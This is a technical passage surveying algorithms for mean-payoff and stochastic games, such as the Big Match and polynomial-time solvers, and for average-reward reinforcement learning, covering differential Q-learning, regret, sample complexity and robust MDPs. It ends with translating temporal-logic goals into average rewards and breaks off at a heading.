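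Deciding whether Max can force an average of at least λ1 from a given vertex is in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. If the answer is yes, a positional policy for Max proves it. We can check this proof in polynomial time by fixing the policy and finding the worst cycle Min can reach. If the answer is no, a positional policy for Min proves it in the same way. If the problem were also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the two classes would be equal, which few researchers expect.

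Finding the right policy is harder than checking it. If Max owns 50 vertices with two moves each, Max has 2⁵⁰ positional policies, or about 10¹⁵. Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan published an algorithm in 1988 that adjusts potentials, another name for biases. In 1996, Zwick and Paterson published a version of value iteration that takes a maximum at Max's vertices and a minimum at Min's.

If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to W, value iteration can identify the exact value after more than 2n³W steps. Fewer than n steps fall outside cycles, so the best total over T steps differs from T times the value by at most nW. Dividing that total by T therefore gives the value to within nW/T. The value is the average of some cycle, so it is a fraction with denominator at most n, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/n² apart. When T exceeds 2n³W, the error is less than half that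 distance, so only one such fraction is within the error bound.

If we multiply the rewards of the four-vertex game by 10, then W = 10 and the bound is 1,280 updates. Adding six more digits to the rewards would multiply the bound by a million. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them.

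Policy iteration also has versions for games, and they are usually fast in practice. Asadi and colleagues explain this with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the graph and the rewards, and a little random noise then changes each reward. They prove that for games without chance vertices, a variant of policy iteration takes polynomial time in expectation over the noise. Earlier work covered only games where every vertex has the same value, and showed only that a long run is unlikely. That guarantee is weaker because a slow run can't be restarted with fresh noise. The result can't extend to policy iteration with chance moves, which can take more than polynomial time even with noise and a single player.

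### Polynomial time

For decades nobody knew whether the threshold problem had a polynomial-time algorithm. The first big advance came in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from them, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, stochastic games and parity games, whose goals are logical. One of these algorithms handles games with any number of chance vertices and runs in time 2 to the power O((log L)²), where L is the input length. This is roughly L to the power log L, so the exponent grows, but very slowly.

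In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with any fixed number of chance vertices, including none. It finds the exact value of every vertex and optimal positional policies for both players. Games without chance vertices, such as the one with A, B, C and D, can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

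The algorithm starts with discounted games that have no chance vertices and keeps one positional policy for each player. From each vertex v, Max's policy guarantees at least some score L(v) and Min's holds the score to at most some U(v), so the value lies between them. Let W now stand for the largest gap U(v) − L(v). Each round narrows it:

1. Compute L and U from each player's best response to the other's current policy.
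2. Guess that the value at each vertex is halfway between L and U.
3. Solve an auxiliary problem that corrects each guess by at most W/4 and suggests a move at each vertex.
4. Let Max adopt the suggested move wherever the corrected guess minus W/4 is above L, and let Min adopt it wherever the corrected guess plus W/4 is below U.

Lu and colleagues prove that Max's new guarantee is at least the corrected guess minus W/4 and Min's is at most the corrected guess plus W/4, so the new gap is at most W/2. Step 3 uses a search method adapted from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming.

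The gap at least halves each round, and it eventually reaches exactly zero because each player has finitely many positional policies, so the gap can take only finitely many values. In the four-vertex game with a discount factor very close to 1, Max's normalised guarantee is about 0.633 or 0.7, depending on the policy, and Min's is about 0.75 or 0.7. If both players start with their worse policy, the gap is about 0.117. After one round it is at most 0.058, so it must be about 0.05 or 0. After two rounds it is at most 0.029, so it must be 0.

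A large game may have exponentially many possible gaps, but Lu and colleagues show that they all fall into polynomially many ranges, and that repeated halving passes through each range in polynomially many rounds. This holds for every discount factor, regardless of how many digits the rewards have.

To handle a chance vertex, the algorithm replaces it with an end point of unknown value x, which leaves a smaller game with one fewer chance vertex. Only one x equals the average value of the vertex's possible continuations. If x is too high, that average is below x, and if x is too low, it is above x. The algorithm solves the smaller game with x left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two expressions that contain x, it finds the x at which they are equal and solves the smaller game with that number to learn whether the true x is higher or lower. Each comparison needs another run of the smaller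 game's solver, so each chance vertex roughly squares the bound on the number of operations.

The last step is to pick a discount factor so close to 1 that any policies optimal for it are also optimal for every larger factor below 1, and hence for the long-run average. The factor may have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and one chance vertex, so the solver's running time had to be independent of the factor.

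Four days after OpenAI's linear-programming release, Kalai also listed a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where the players take turns and see everything. That description does not limit the number of chance vertices. Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that the problems of solving such games for average reward, discounted reward and the chance of reaching a target are equivalent up to polynomial factors, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one payoff gives one for all three.

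### Values without policies

With discounted rewards, a player who knows the value of every vertex can play optimally by choosing, at each vertex, a move that attains the maximum or minimum in the value equation. This doesn't work for the long-run average. All four vertices in the example have value 0.7, so Max can't use the values to decide whether to move from A to B or to C.

Dorfman and Zwick prove that for games without chance vertices, finding optimal policies from the values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. Knowing one player's optimal policy doesn't make it easier to find the other's. To prove this, they take a game where every value is 0 and add a move from each of Min's vertices to a place where the reward is 0 forever. Always taking this exit is an obvious optimal policy for Min. But an optimal policy for Max has to guarantee at least 0 even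 if Min never takes the exit, so it must also be optimal in the original game.

Finding a best response to an optimal policy is easy, but that response may not itself be optimal. If Max always moves from A to C, Min gets 0.7 with either move at B, so moving from B to A is a best response. This move isn't optimal, because Max could then move from A to B instead and average 0.75.

Now that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these games, the policies can also be recovered in polynomial time, but only by solving the game again. A stored solution should therefore include the policies or the biases along with the values. Dorfman and Zwick note that the optimal moves are again easy to find from the gains and biases together.

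### Moving at the same time: the Big Match

Positional policies stop being enough if the players move simultaneously. The standard example comes from Gillette's 1957 paper and later acquired the name "Big Match". Each day Min secretly picks heads or tails, and Max guesses which:

| | Min picks heads | Min picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Max guesses heads | 1 today, and the game continues | 0 today, and the game continues |
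| Max guesses tails | 0 today and every day after | 1 today and every day after |

Min can hold the expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. If Max guesses heads forever, the running average tends to 1/2, and if Max ever guesses tails, the payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Securing 1/2 is much harder for Max. Suppose Max guesses tails with the same probability p every day. If p is 0, Min picks tails forever and Max earns nothing. If p is positive, Min picks heads forever, and Max almost surely guesses tails eventually and is wrong. Every such policy therefore guarantees only 0.

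Finite memory doesn't help Max if Min can work out the memory's current state. Min picks heads whenever Max has some chance of guessing tails, and tails whenever Max has none. With finitely many memory states, the positive chances of guessing tails have a smallest value. So almost surely, either Max eventually guesses tails and loses everything, or Min picks heads on only finitely many more days, and the payoff is 0 in both cases.

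Letting the probability depend on the day doesn't help either. The chance that Max first guesses tails after day n shrinks to 0 as n grows, so Min can pick heads until that chance is tiny and tails from then on. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, uses the Big Match as the standard example of a game where a player has to react to the history of play.

The difficulty does not arise for a fixed discount factor γ < 1, because Max can guarantee a normalised score of exactly 1/2 by guessing tails with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) every day, which is about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability tends to 0 and the policy approaches "always guess heads", which guarantees nothing. A finite MDP, by contrast, always has a Blackwell optimal positional policy.

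Blackwell and Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968 with a policy that depends on Min's past choices. Max fixes a whole number N and tracks m, which is N plus the number of heads Min has picked so far minus the number of tails. Max guesses tails with probability 1/(m + 1)². While Max is ahead, m is large and Max rarely risks guessing tails. As Max falls behind, the probability rises, and it reaches 1 when m = 0.

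This policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. To see why, give each position m the worth m/(2(m + 1)). If Min picks heads, the game ends with payoff 0 with probability 1/(m + 1)² and otherwise moves to m + 1. The expected worth afterwards is

m(m + 2)/(m + 1)² × (m + 1)/(2(m + 2)) = m/(2(m + 1)),

the same as before. If Min picks tails and m is at least 1, the game ends with payoff 1 or moves to m − 1, and the expected worth is

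1/(m + 1)² + m(m + 2)/(m + 1)² × (m − 1)/(2m) = m/(2(m + 1)),

again unchanged. At m = 0 the worth is 0, so it can't fall. Whatever Min does, then, the expected worth never drops below its starting level. If the game never ends, tails never outnumber heads by more than N, so the running average after n days is at least 1/2 − N/(2n) and its liminf is at least 1/2. That is more than the worth of any position, so the expected payoff is at least the starting worth.

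In this game, Max can therefore guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as desired, but not exactly 1/2. Blackwell and Ferguson stated their result for the limsup of the running averages, but the calculation shows that their policy does as well under the liminf.

In 1981, Mertens and Neyman extended this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions. For every ε > 0, each player has a single policy that comes within ε of the value over all sufficiently long finite horizons, for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, and, as Neyman recounts, for the liminf average. These policies also keep a score of how well the game has gone so far. At each stage, the player acts as if rewards were discounted, with a discount factor that depends on this score. Applying the theorem to both players shows that liminf and limsup give the same value here too, because Max can keep the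 liminf from falling more than ε below the value, and Min, whose payoff is the negative of Max's, can keep the limsup from exceeding it by more than ε.

Simultaneous moves also split the payoff-1 requirement into two. Suppose Max is hiding from Min, who has one snowball. Each turn, Max hides or runs home while Min waits or throws. If Max runs while Min waits, Max gets home and earns 1 forever. If Max runs while Min throws, Max is hit and earns 0 forever. If Max hides while Min throws, Min has no snowball left and Max can run home safely. If Max hides while Min waits, Max earns 0 for that turn and the situation repeats.

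Max can get payoff 1 with probability at least 0.99 by running with probability 0.01 each turn. If Min ever throws, the snowball hits with probability at most 0.01, and if Min never throws, Max almost surely gets home. Running with a smaller probability brings the guarantee as close to 1 as Max likes. But no policy guarantees payoff 1 almost surely, because Min can throw on the first turn when Max has any chance of running, or wait forever if there is no such turn.

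## Learning a policy when the model is unknown

Policy iteration, linear programming and value iteration all take the transition probabilities as input, but a new owner of the breakdown machine may not know how often running it causes a breakdown. A reinforcement learner learns by acting in each state and observing the reward and the next state. A model-based learner uses these observations to estimate the transition probabilities, then solves the estimated model. A model-free learner learns how good each action is without estimating those probabilities.

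### The optimality equation

The gain and bias equations for a known model described one fixed policy. Learning algorithms mostly use a version that describes the best policy, with one equation for each state–action pair. If the optimal gain g is the same from every state, it reads

q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ P(s′|s, a) max q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The number q(s, a) is the bias of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest q in every state.

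For the machine without the overhaul, g is 10/11. If we set the highest q in up to 0, the solution is

q(up, run) = 0, q(up, slow) ≈ −0.109, q(down, repair) ≈ −0.909.

Going slow once costs 0.109 because it earns 0.8 instead of the average 0.909 and leaves the machine up.

Adding the same constant to every q gives another solution, and some problems have other solutions too. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) describes a problem with two states, where staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. The optimal gain is 1, and the values of staying in the two states can differ by any amount up to 1.

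### Differential Q-learning by hand

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model-free algorithm called differential Q-learning. The learner keeps a table Q of estimates of q and a single number ḡ, its estimate of the optimal gain. After it takes action a in state s, earns r and arrives in s′, it makes three calculations:

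1. δ = r − ḡ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
2. Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ
3. ḡ ← ḡ + ηαδ

The error δ is the gap between the two sides of the optimality equation, with the observed next state in place of the expectation. The second line partly closes this gap, by an amount that depends on the step size α. The third line moves the gain estimate in the same direction, with the step scaled by a positive constant η.

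Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α and η are both 1/2. The machine runs and survives, runs again and breaks, and then the owner repairs it:

| Observation | δ | Changed entry of Q | New ḡ |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, run, reward 1, up | 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Q(up, run) = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| up, run, reward 1, down | 1 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.25 | Q(up, run) = 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| down, repair, reward 0, up | 0 − 0.3125 + 0.625 − 0 = 0.3125 | Q(down, repair) ≈ 0.156 | about 0.391 |

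Every change to ḡ is η times a change to the table, so here ḡ always equals half the sum of the entries. This determines the free constant in the optimality equation. Once ḡ reaches 10/11, the entries add up to 20/11, and the only solution with that sum has Q(up, run) ≈ 0.945, Q(up, slow) ≈ 0.836 and Q(down, repair) ≈ 0.036.

Setting ḡ to the average of the rewards received would be simpler, but that would estimate the gain of whatever policy produced the data. If the owner tosses a coin to choose between running and going slow, to learn about both, the rewards average 0.857. Differential Q-learning can still find 10/11 from the same data.

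Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar published its predecessor, RVI Q-learning, in 2001. That algorithm subtracts a reference value computed from the table, such as one chosen entry, instead of ḡ. Wan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a queue with ten servers and customers of four priorities. The results of RVI Q-learning varied widely depending on which of the 88 possible entries was the reference, and were poor when that entry's state-action pair rarely occurred. Differential Q-learning did well over a broad range of settings.

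### When the gain estimate converges

The 2020 convergence theorem has five conditions:

- the MDP is communicating;
- the solution q is unique up to a constant;
- each state–action pair has its own step sizes, which shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k at the pair's k-th update;
- the learner updates every pair infinitely often;
- the ratio between the update frequencies of the most and least updated pairs stays finite.

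Then ḡ almost surely converges to the optimal gain, and so does the gain of the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

*On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) dropped the uniqueness condition. Wan, Yu and Sutton later pointed out a gap in the original proof and gave a full one for weakly communicating MDPs, which may also have states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. Their proof uses a stricter form of the last two conditions, in which every pair must receive a positive share of the updates, spread evenly over time. A learner meets this requirement if it uses step sizes of 1/k and eventually settles on a fixed randomized policy that tries every action. Every greedy policy is then optimal from some finite time on.

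Discounted Q-learning needs only much weaker conditions on the order of updates. A discounted update reduces the distance between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value, so errors shrink toward zero. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) calls the corresponding average-reward update "merely nonexpansive", meaning that it never increases this distance but may not reduce it.

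Blaser, Wang and Zhang note in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* that practitioners also don't follow the step-size condition, since they don't tie step sizes to visit counts. The paper addresses this problem for differential temporal-difference learning, a related method that estimates the values of a given policy.

### Regret and the learner's own play

A learner that keeps exploring can find the best policy and still never achieve the best average. Suppose the owner knows that running is better, but still goes slow on a tenth of the steps when the machine is up, to keep updating the estimates. The average is then 0.98/1.09, or about 0.899, which falls just short of a threshold of 0.9 that the greedy policy meets.

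Regret measures what the learner actually earns. After n steps it is

Rₙ = n g − (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁),

the shortfall against earning the optimal gain at every step. Dividing by n gives aₙ = g − Rₙ/n. If the regret on a play grows more slowly than n, then Rₙ/n tends to 0 and the running averages tend to g. The play therefore has payoff g under the liminf definition, even if the learner never stops changing its policy. If g is 1, the play satisfies the qualitative constraint, even if the learner never stops making mistakes.

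A bound on the expected regret is not enough for this. In the earlier example where the n-th block consisted of 0s with probability 1/n, the expected regret per step tended to 0, but almost every play had payoff 0.

Most published regret bounds hold with probability 1 − δ for a run whose length T the learner knows in advance. To cover an endless play, the learner can restart the algorithm in phases, where phase k lasts k² steps and has a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many phases fail. If regret grows like the square root of the run length, a successful phase k adds regret of about k, up to logarithmic factors. After K phases, the learner has taken about K³/3 steps with regret of order K², and an unfinished phase adds at most (K + 1)² more. Regret per step therefore tends to 0 almost surely.

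### The bias span

The bias span H is the difference between the highest and the lowest optimal bias of any state. When H is large, a small error in an estimated probability can cause a large error in the estimated value of an action. For the machine, H is only 10/11, the reward lost by starting down instead of up. If a repair takes 100 steps, however, going slow is the best policy, with gain 0.8, and a machine that has just broken is 80 units behind. An error of 0.01 in the owner's estimate of the breakdown probability then changes the estimated value of one run by 0.8, as much as the reward for a whole step of going slow.

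The diameter D is a cruder measure of difficulty. It is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The original machine has diameter 10, because even the fastest policy for reaching a breakdown takes ten runs on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter.

Auer and colleagues proved in 2008 that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT) on all problems with S states, A actions and diameter D. Their own algorithm, UCRL2, had regret of order DS√(AT). Later algorithms replaced the diameter by the span and brought the rate down to √(HSAT), the best possible, but some needed astronomically long runs to reach it. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, cut this start-up time drastically. The last column of the table gives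 it for a problem with ten states, ten actions and a span of 10, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Must know the span? | Regret in long runs | Steps before the optimal rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2008) | no | DS√(AT) | never reaches it |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | no | √(HSAT) | 10⁷⁰ |
| FOCUS (2026), span known | yes | √(HSAT) | 10⁵ |
| FOCUS (2026), span unknown | no | √((H + 1)SAT) | 10⁶ |

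FOCUS is model-based and assumes a weakly communicating MDP. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each action led to each next state, and use the frequencies as estimated probabilities.
2. Add a bonus to the value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, and it is smaller if the possible next states have similar values.
3. Solve the estimated model with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, capping the difference between the values of any two states.
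4. Act greedily until the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled, then solve the model again.

The bonus makes a rarely tried action look better than it probably is, so the learner tries it until there is evidence against it. If transitions are deterministic, the variance part of the bonus is zero, and the regret grows only logarithmically with T.

The cap in step 3 depends on whether the learner knows the span. A learner that knows H sets the cap to 2H. Otherwise it uses √(T/(S³A)), which is large enough only once T is of order H²S³A. With prior knowledge, the start-up part of the regret grows in proportion to H. Zamir and colleagues prove that without it, no algorithm can achieve a lower power than H².

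### Learning with a discount factor close to 1

FOCUS solves discounted problems, although its goal is the average. Kazemi and colleagues argue that discounting is ill-suited to continuing tasks. It favours early rewards, so γ has to be close to 1, and how close depends on probabilities the learner doesn't know. With the overhaul available, the normalised discounted scores from up are 0.95γ for overhauling and 1/(1 + 0.1γ) for always running, so the learner will prefer the overhaul only if γ is above about 0.960. If the overhaul succeeded with probability 0.92 instead of 0.95, γ would have to be above 0.989.

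Raising γ also slows learning. At γ = 0.999, halving an error takes about 700 updates at the guaranteed rate. Kazemi and colleagues repeat a more basic objection from Naik and colleagues (2019). In large problems, the learner replaces the table with a neural network that can't represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may have the best discounted value from some states and another from others, so there may be no unambiguous best policy.

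Constraints add a further difficulty, because a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on average cost (*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, 2026). For example, a policy that has cost 0 for the first 50 steps and cost 1 at every later step has a normalised discounted cost of about 0.005 at γ = 0.9, but its average cost is 1.

Zamir and colleagues avoid the problem of finding the right γ by tying it to the length of the run. They compare the learner's rewards with (1 − γ)V(s), where V(s) is the best discounted value from the state s the learner is in. In a weakly communicating MDP, the ordinary regret exceeds this discounted regret by at most

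(1 − γ) × (span of V) × T,

and the span of V is at most 2H. With γ = 1 − 1/T, discounting therefore adds at most 2H to the regret over the whole run, less than two units of reward for the original machine. The learner doesn't need the exact γ at which the best discounted policy becomes optimal on average, because a nearly optimal policy is good enough.

This works only if the discounted bound is sharp. A bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ) would become proportional to T, which would make it uninformative. FOCUS's bound depends on the span of V instead. So discounting can be a sound way to optimize the average for finite tables. These proofs don't cover neural networks, so the objection about them still stands.

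### How many samples are enough

If the learner has a simulator, it can sample a next state from any state–action pair and doesn't need to earn reward while it learns. Researchers then measure a method by its sample complexity, which is the number of samples it needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best.

The simplest method draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and solves the resulting model. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) settled that, with a fixed discount factor γ, this method needs on the order of SA log(SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples.

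Getting from there to the average takes some care. Discounted values are about 1/(1 − γ) times as large as averages, so an error of ε in the average corresponds to a discounted error of ε/(1 − γ). This reduces the count to SA/((1 − γ)ε²). But the discount factor itself causes an error of about (1 − γ)H, so 1 − γ must be about ε/H, and the total becomes SAH/ε³. Zurek and Chen save a factor of 1/ε by replacing one factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted bound with the span. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

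| Method | Assumption | Samples | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| solve the estimated model with γ tied to the number of samples | weakly communicating | SAH/ε² | an upper bound on H |
| solve the estimated model for the average directly | communicating | SAD/ε² | none |

Their lower bounds match both rates up to constant factors for learners that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. Their earlier work, from 2025, comes close to the first rate without knowing H by using the data to choose among several discount factors.

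These guarantees cover the worst problem of a given size, and their constants are large. For the machine, with an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the direct method's bound is about 2.6 billion samples per pair. But the owner only has to learn that the breakdown probability is below 0.25, the value at which running and going slow are equally good. The true probability is 0.1, so a hundred trial runs would almost certainly be enough.

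Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, take such differences into account. They assume a weakly communicating MDP and study a version of the algorithm that samples every state-action pair once per iteration. With suitable step sizes, the expected loss of the greedy policy after n iterations is of order 1/n, so about 1/ε iterations are enough for an expected loss of ε. A finite problem has finitely many positional policies, so the greedy policy's loss is either zero or at least some gap Δ. The loss is therefore at most its square divided by Δ. The squared error in the optimality equation bounds the squared loss, and they show that the squared error falls like 1/n.

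This doesn't contradict the 1/ε² lower bound, because the constant depends on the problem and grows roughly like 1/Δ⁷ as the gap shrinks. The machine has a gap of 0.109, but a breakdown probability of 0.24 would reduce it to 0.006 and make the guarantee far weaker. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) obtains a rate of 1/ε² for Q-learning under a reachability condition.

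Without a simulator, the learner must get all its data from a single play. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) proves the first such guarantees for weakly communicating MDPs without further assumptions on the data. The learner tries all actions until it has left the transient states, lists the states that keep recurring, and then runs value iteration on sampled transitions. After each update it mixes in a little of its starting table, which makes the errors shrink even though the update is only nonexpansive. This method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, and a second method, which improves a policy directly, needs on the order of 1/ε⁴. A variant of the first method needs no prior knowledge of the problem but applies only to communicating MDPs. In theory these methods supersede differential Q-learning, whose convergence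 theorem gives no rate, but Kazemi and colleagues still used differential Q-learning for their experiments in 2026.

### When the real machine differs from the simulator

A simulator may be slightly wrong, in which case the learner faces a robust MDP. It samples from a nominal model, and the worst case is taken over every model in which each row of transition probabilities differs from the nominal row by at most σ, again measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Yang, Chen and Chi found the optimal sample complexity, up to logarithmic factors, in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper that shares its main title with the 2023 paper cited earlier.

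The best robust average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal one, where H₀ is the nominal span. Suppose running the machine breaks it with probability up to 0.12 instead of 0.1, so σ is 0.02. The average of "always run" then falls by up to 0.016, which is within the bound σH₀ = 0.018. An owner who can tolerate an error of 0.05 can therefore ignore the uncertainty.

Let Hσ be the span of the robust problem. If ε is at least about σH₀, the learner needs on the order of SA min(H₀, Hσ)/ε² samples. For smaller ε, it needs on the order of SAσHσ²/ε² more. Yang and colleagues achieve these rates whether or not the learner knows the spans.

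They assume that every policy has only one recurrent class under every allowed model. The two-state example with a reward for staying violates this, because "always stay" has two recurrent classes. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes weak communication and gives finite-sample guarantees. It defines the gain with a limsup, but for the positional policies it considers, this equals the liminf under any fixed model.

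### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner can always recover from a bad experiment in a weakly communicating MDP, but it cannot recover from a failed overhaul. Suppose the owner has one machine and knows everything about it except whether an overhaul succeeds with probability 0.95 or 0.05. The owner can find out only by trying an overhaul. Let p be the probability that a given learner ever tries one. This probability is the same in both cases because they look identical until the first overhaul.

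- If overhauls usually succeed, the best gain is 0.95, and the learner's expected average falls short of it by at least 0.041(1 − p).
- If they usually fail, the best gain is 10/11, and the learner falls short by at least 0.859p.

No p makes both losses 0. The best compromise, p ≈ 0.045, still loses about 0.039 per step forever in each case, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than n.

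One remedy is to gather data from more than one play. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives an algorithm for MDPs with several end components. The algorithm needs to know only the transition graph, which records the states each action can lead to. It splits the process into parts much as the methods for a known model do, but it learns the best average within each part by RVI Q-learning and uses ordinary Q-learning to choose whether to stay in a part or leave it.

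Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates almost surely converge to the optimal gains and that the policies are optimal from some finite time on, but they give no rate of convergence. The learner needs data from every relevant part of the process, so it may require a simulator or several machines, and it may wreck some of those machines. If the rewards are also known, the transition graph alone determines whether payoff 1 can be achieved almost surely, but no finite amount of data can prove that a transition never happens.

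An owner with a single machine could instead ask for help from someone who knows the machine. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the learner a mentor and proves that, for policy classes of limited complexity, the learner's regret and the number of questions it asks can both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

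## Turning a temporal-logic goal into a long-run average reward

Many long-run tasks are yes-or-no goals, such as "visit the charger again and again" or "repair every breakdown". To apply an average-reward learning algorithm to such a task, a designer needs rewards for which the policies with the highest average reward are also the most likely to meet the goal. Such rewards are easy to get wrong, and for some goals no reward on single steps has this property.

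### Goals as formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds goals from facts that are true or false at each step, such as c for "the robot is at the charger". Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X c | c is true at the next step |
| F c | c is true now or at some later step |
| G c | c is true from now on |
| d U c | c is true at some step, and d at every step before it |
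| G F c | c is true infinitely often |
| F G c | from some step on, c is always true |

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If p means "the car arrives at the station", the formula is (not p) U (p and X G not p).

A Büchi automaton checks a goal by reading a play step by step. It has finitely many states, and the facts at each step determine how it can move between them. Some of its transitions are accepting, and it accepts a play if it can take accepting transitions infinitely often. An automaton for the petrol station only has to count visits:

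| Automaton state | No visit at this step | Visit at this step |
|---|---|---|
| no visit yet | stay | go to "one visit" |
| one visit | stay (accepting) | go to "several visits" |
| several visits | stay | stay |

Büchi automata can express every LTL goal and some goals that LTL can't. The goals they can express are called ω-regular (omega-regular).

### Meeting the goal without earning the average

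Suppose a robot moves between a workbench and a charger one step away, and let c mean that it is at the charger. The goal G F c requires the robot to be at the charger infinitely often. An obvious reward is 1 for each step there and 0 for every other step. But if the robot is there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it meets the goal with an average reward of 0. The goal F G c requires the robot to eventually stay at the charger forever. If it stays for one step, leaves for a step, stays for two, leaves for a step, stays for three, and so on, its average reward is 1, but it fails the goal because it keeps leaving.

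Both plays need infinite memory. Under a finite-memory policy, the robot almost surely either stops visiting the charger or visits it with positive frequency. Chance creates another mismatch, however, which finite memory doesn't remove. Suppose the robot can choose between two plans:

- Dock: with probability 0.9 it stays at the charger forever, and otherwise it loses access forever.
- Patrol: it visits the charger once every hundred steps.

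Docking has an expected average of 0.9 and patrolling only 0.01, but patrolling meets the goal with certainty and docking only with probability 0.9.

### Why rewards on single steps are not enough

Le and colleagues prove that for some goals, every reward function on states and actions has an optimal policy that isn't optimal for the goal. Knowing the transition probabilities when choosing the rewards doesn't help. In their example, a car can stay at home or drive to the petrol station and back. Let r be the reward for staying at home. A car that visits the station once spends all but finitely many steps at home, so its average reward is r, whatever the other rewards are. A car that never leaves home also averages r. Any rewards that make one visit optimal therefore also make never leaving home optimal, even though that fails the goal.

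In this example, a finite part of the play decides whether the goal is met, and averages ignore any finite part. Le and colleagues give another example, with a goal that no finite beginning affects. It resembles the robot's choice, except that instead of docking, the robot can wait at a spot from which it occasionally makes a trip to the charger. If docking always succeeds and the chance of a trip is 0, only docking meets the goal, so the rewards must favour being docked over waiting. Suppose instead that docking fails with a tiny probability and trips have a tiny positive probability. Then waiting meets the goal almost surely and docking doesn't, but the averages have hardly changed and still favour docking. So no single reward function works for all transition probabilities, and a learner doesn't know which ones it faces.

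### Reward machines and the translation that works

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a reward function with a finite memory. At each step it updates its memory and gives a reward that depends on the memory and the transition. For the petrol station, the machine can use the automaton's three states as its memory and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The car then gets the best payoff, 1, by visiting exactly once. A learner can treat each pair of a process state and a memory state as one state of a larger MDP, called the product, whose rewards depend only on the current transition.

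For G F c, paying 1 for each accepting transition would bring back the problem with docking. Le and colleagues instead pay the controller for committing to a way of meeting the goal:

1. Form the product of the process and an automaton for the goal.
2. Find its accepting end components, in which a controller that keeps visiting every state meets the goal.
3. Within these, choose simple accepting components, which have only one action per state.
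4. Pay 1 per step while the play is in a chosen component and follows its action. After any deviation, pay 0 forever.

A play that follows such a component forever has payoff 1 and almost surely meets the goal. Conversely, almost every play that meets the goal enters a chosen component, and the controller could have followed that component from then on. The best expected average therefore equals the highest probability of meeting the goal, and any policy that achieves this average meets the goal with that probability. Every play has payoff 0 or 1, so the logical goal becomes a requirement that the payoff be exactly 1.

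Step 3 is necessary because the robot's whole process is an accepting end component for G F c. If the robot earned 1 just for being in that component, it could stay at the workbench forever. If the chosen component consists of the two moves between workbench and charger, the robot has to shuttle back and forth. A robot that works for nine steps between charges also meets the goal, but its payoff is 0. The translation therefore produces a policy that is best for the goal, but may rule out others that the designer would prefer.

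This construction requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The reward machine is then about as large as the automaton. If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records every transition seen so far and computes the components from this list. A new transition can cancel the penalty for an earlier deviation. Almost surely, the list eventually contains every possible result of the actions taken infinitely often, so a false component can't yield reward 1 forever. Storing the list requires exponentially large memory. Even the robot, with two places and two actions, has eight conceivable transitions and so 256 possible lists.

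### How this fits the earlier impossibility result

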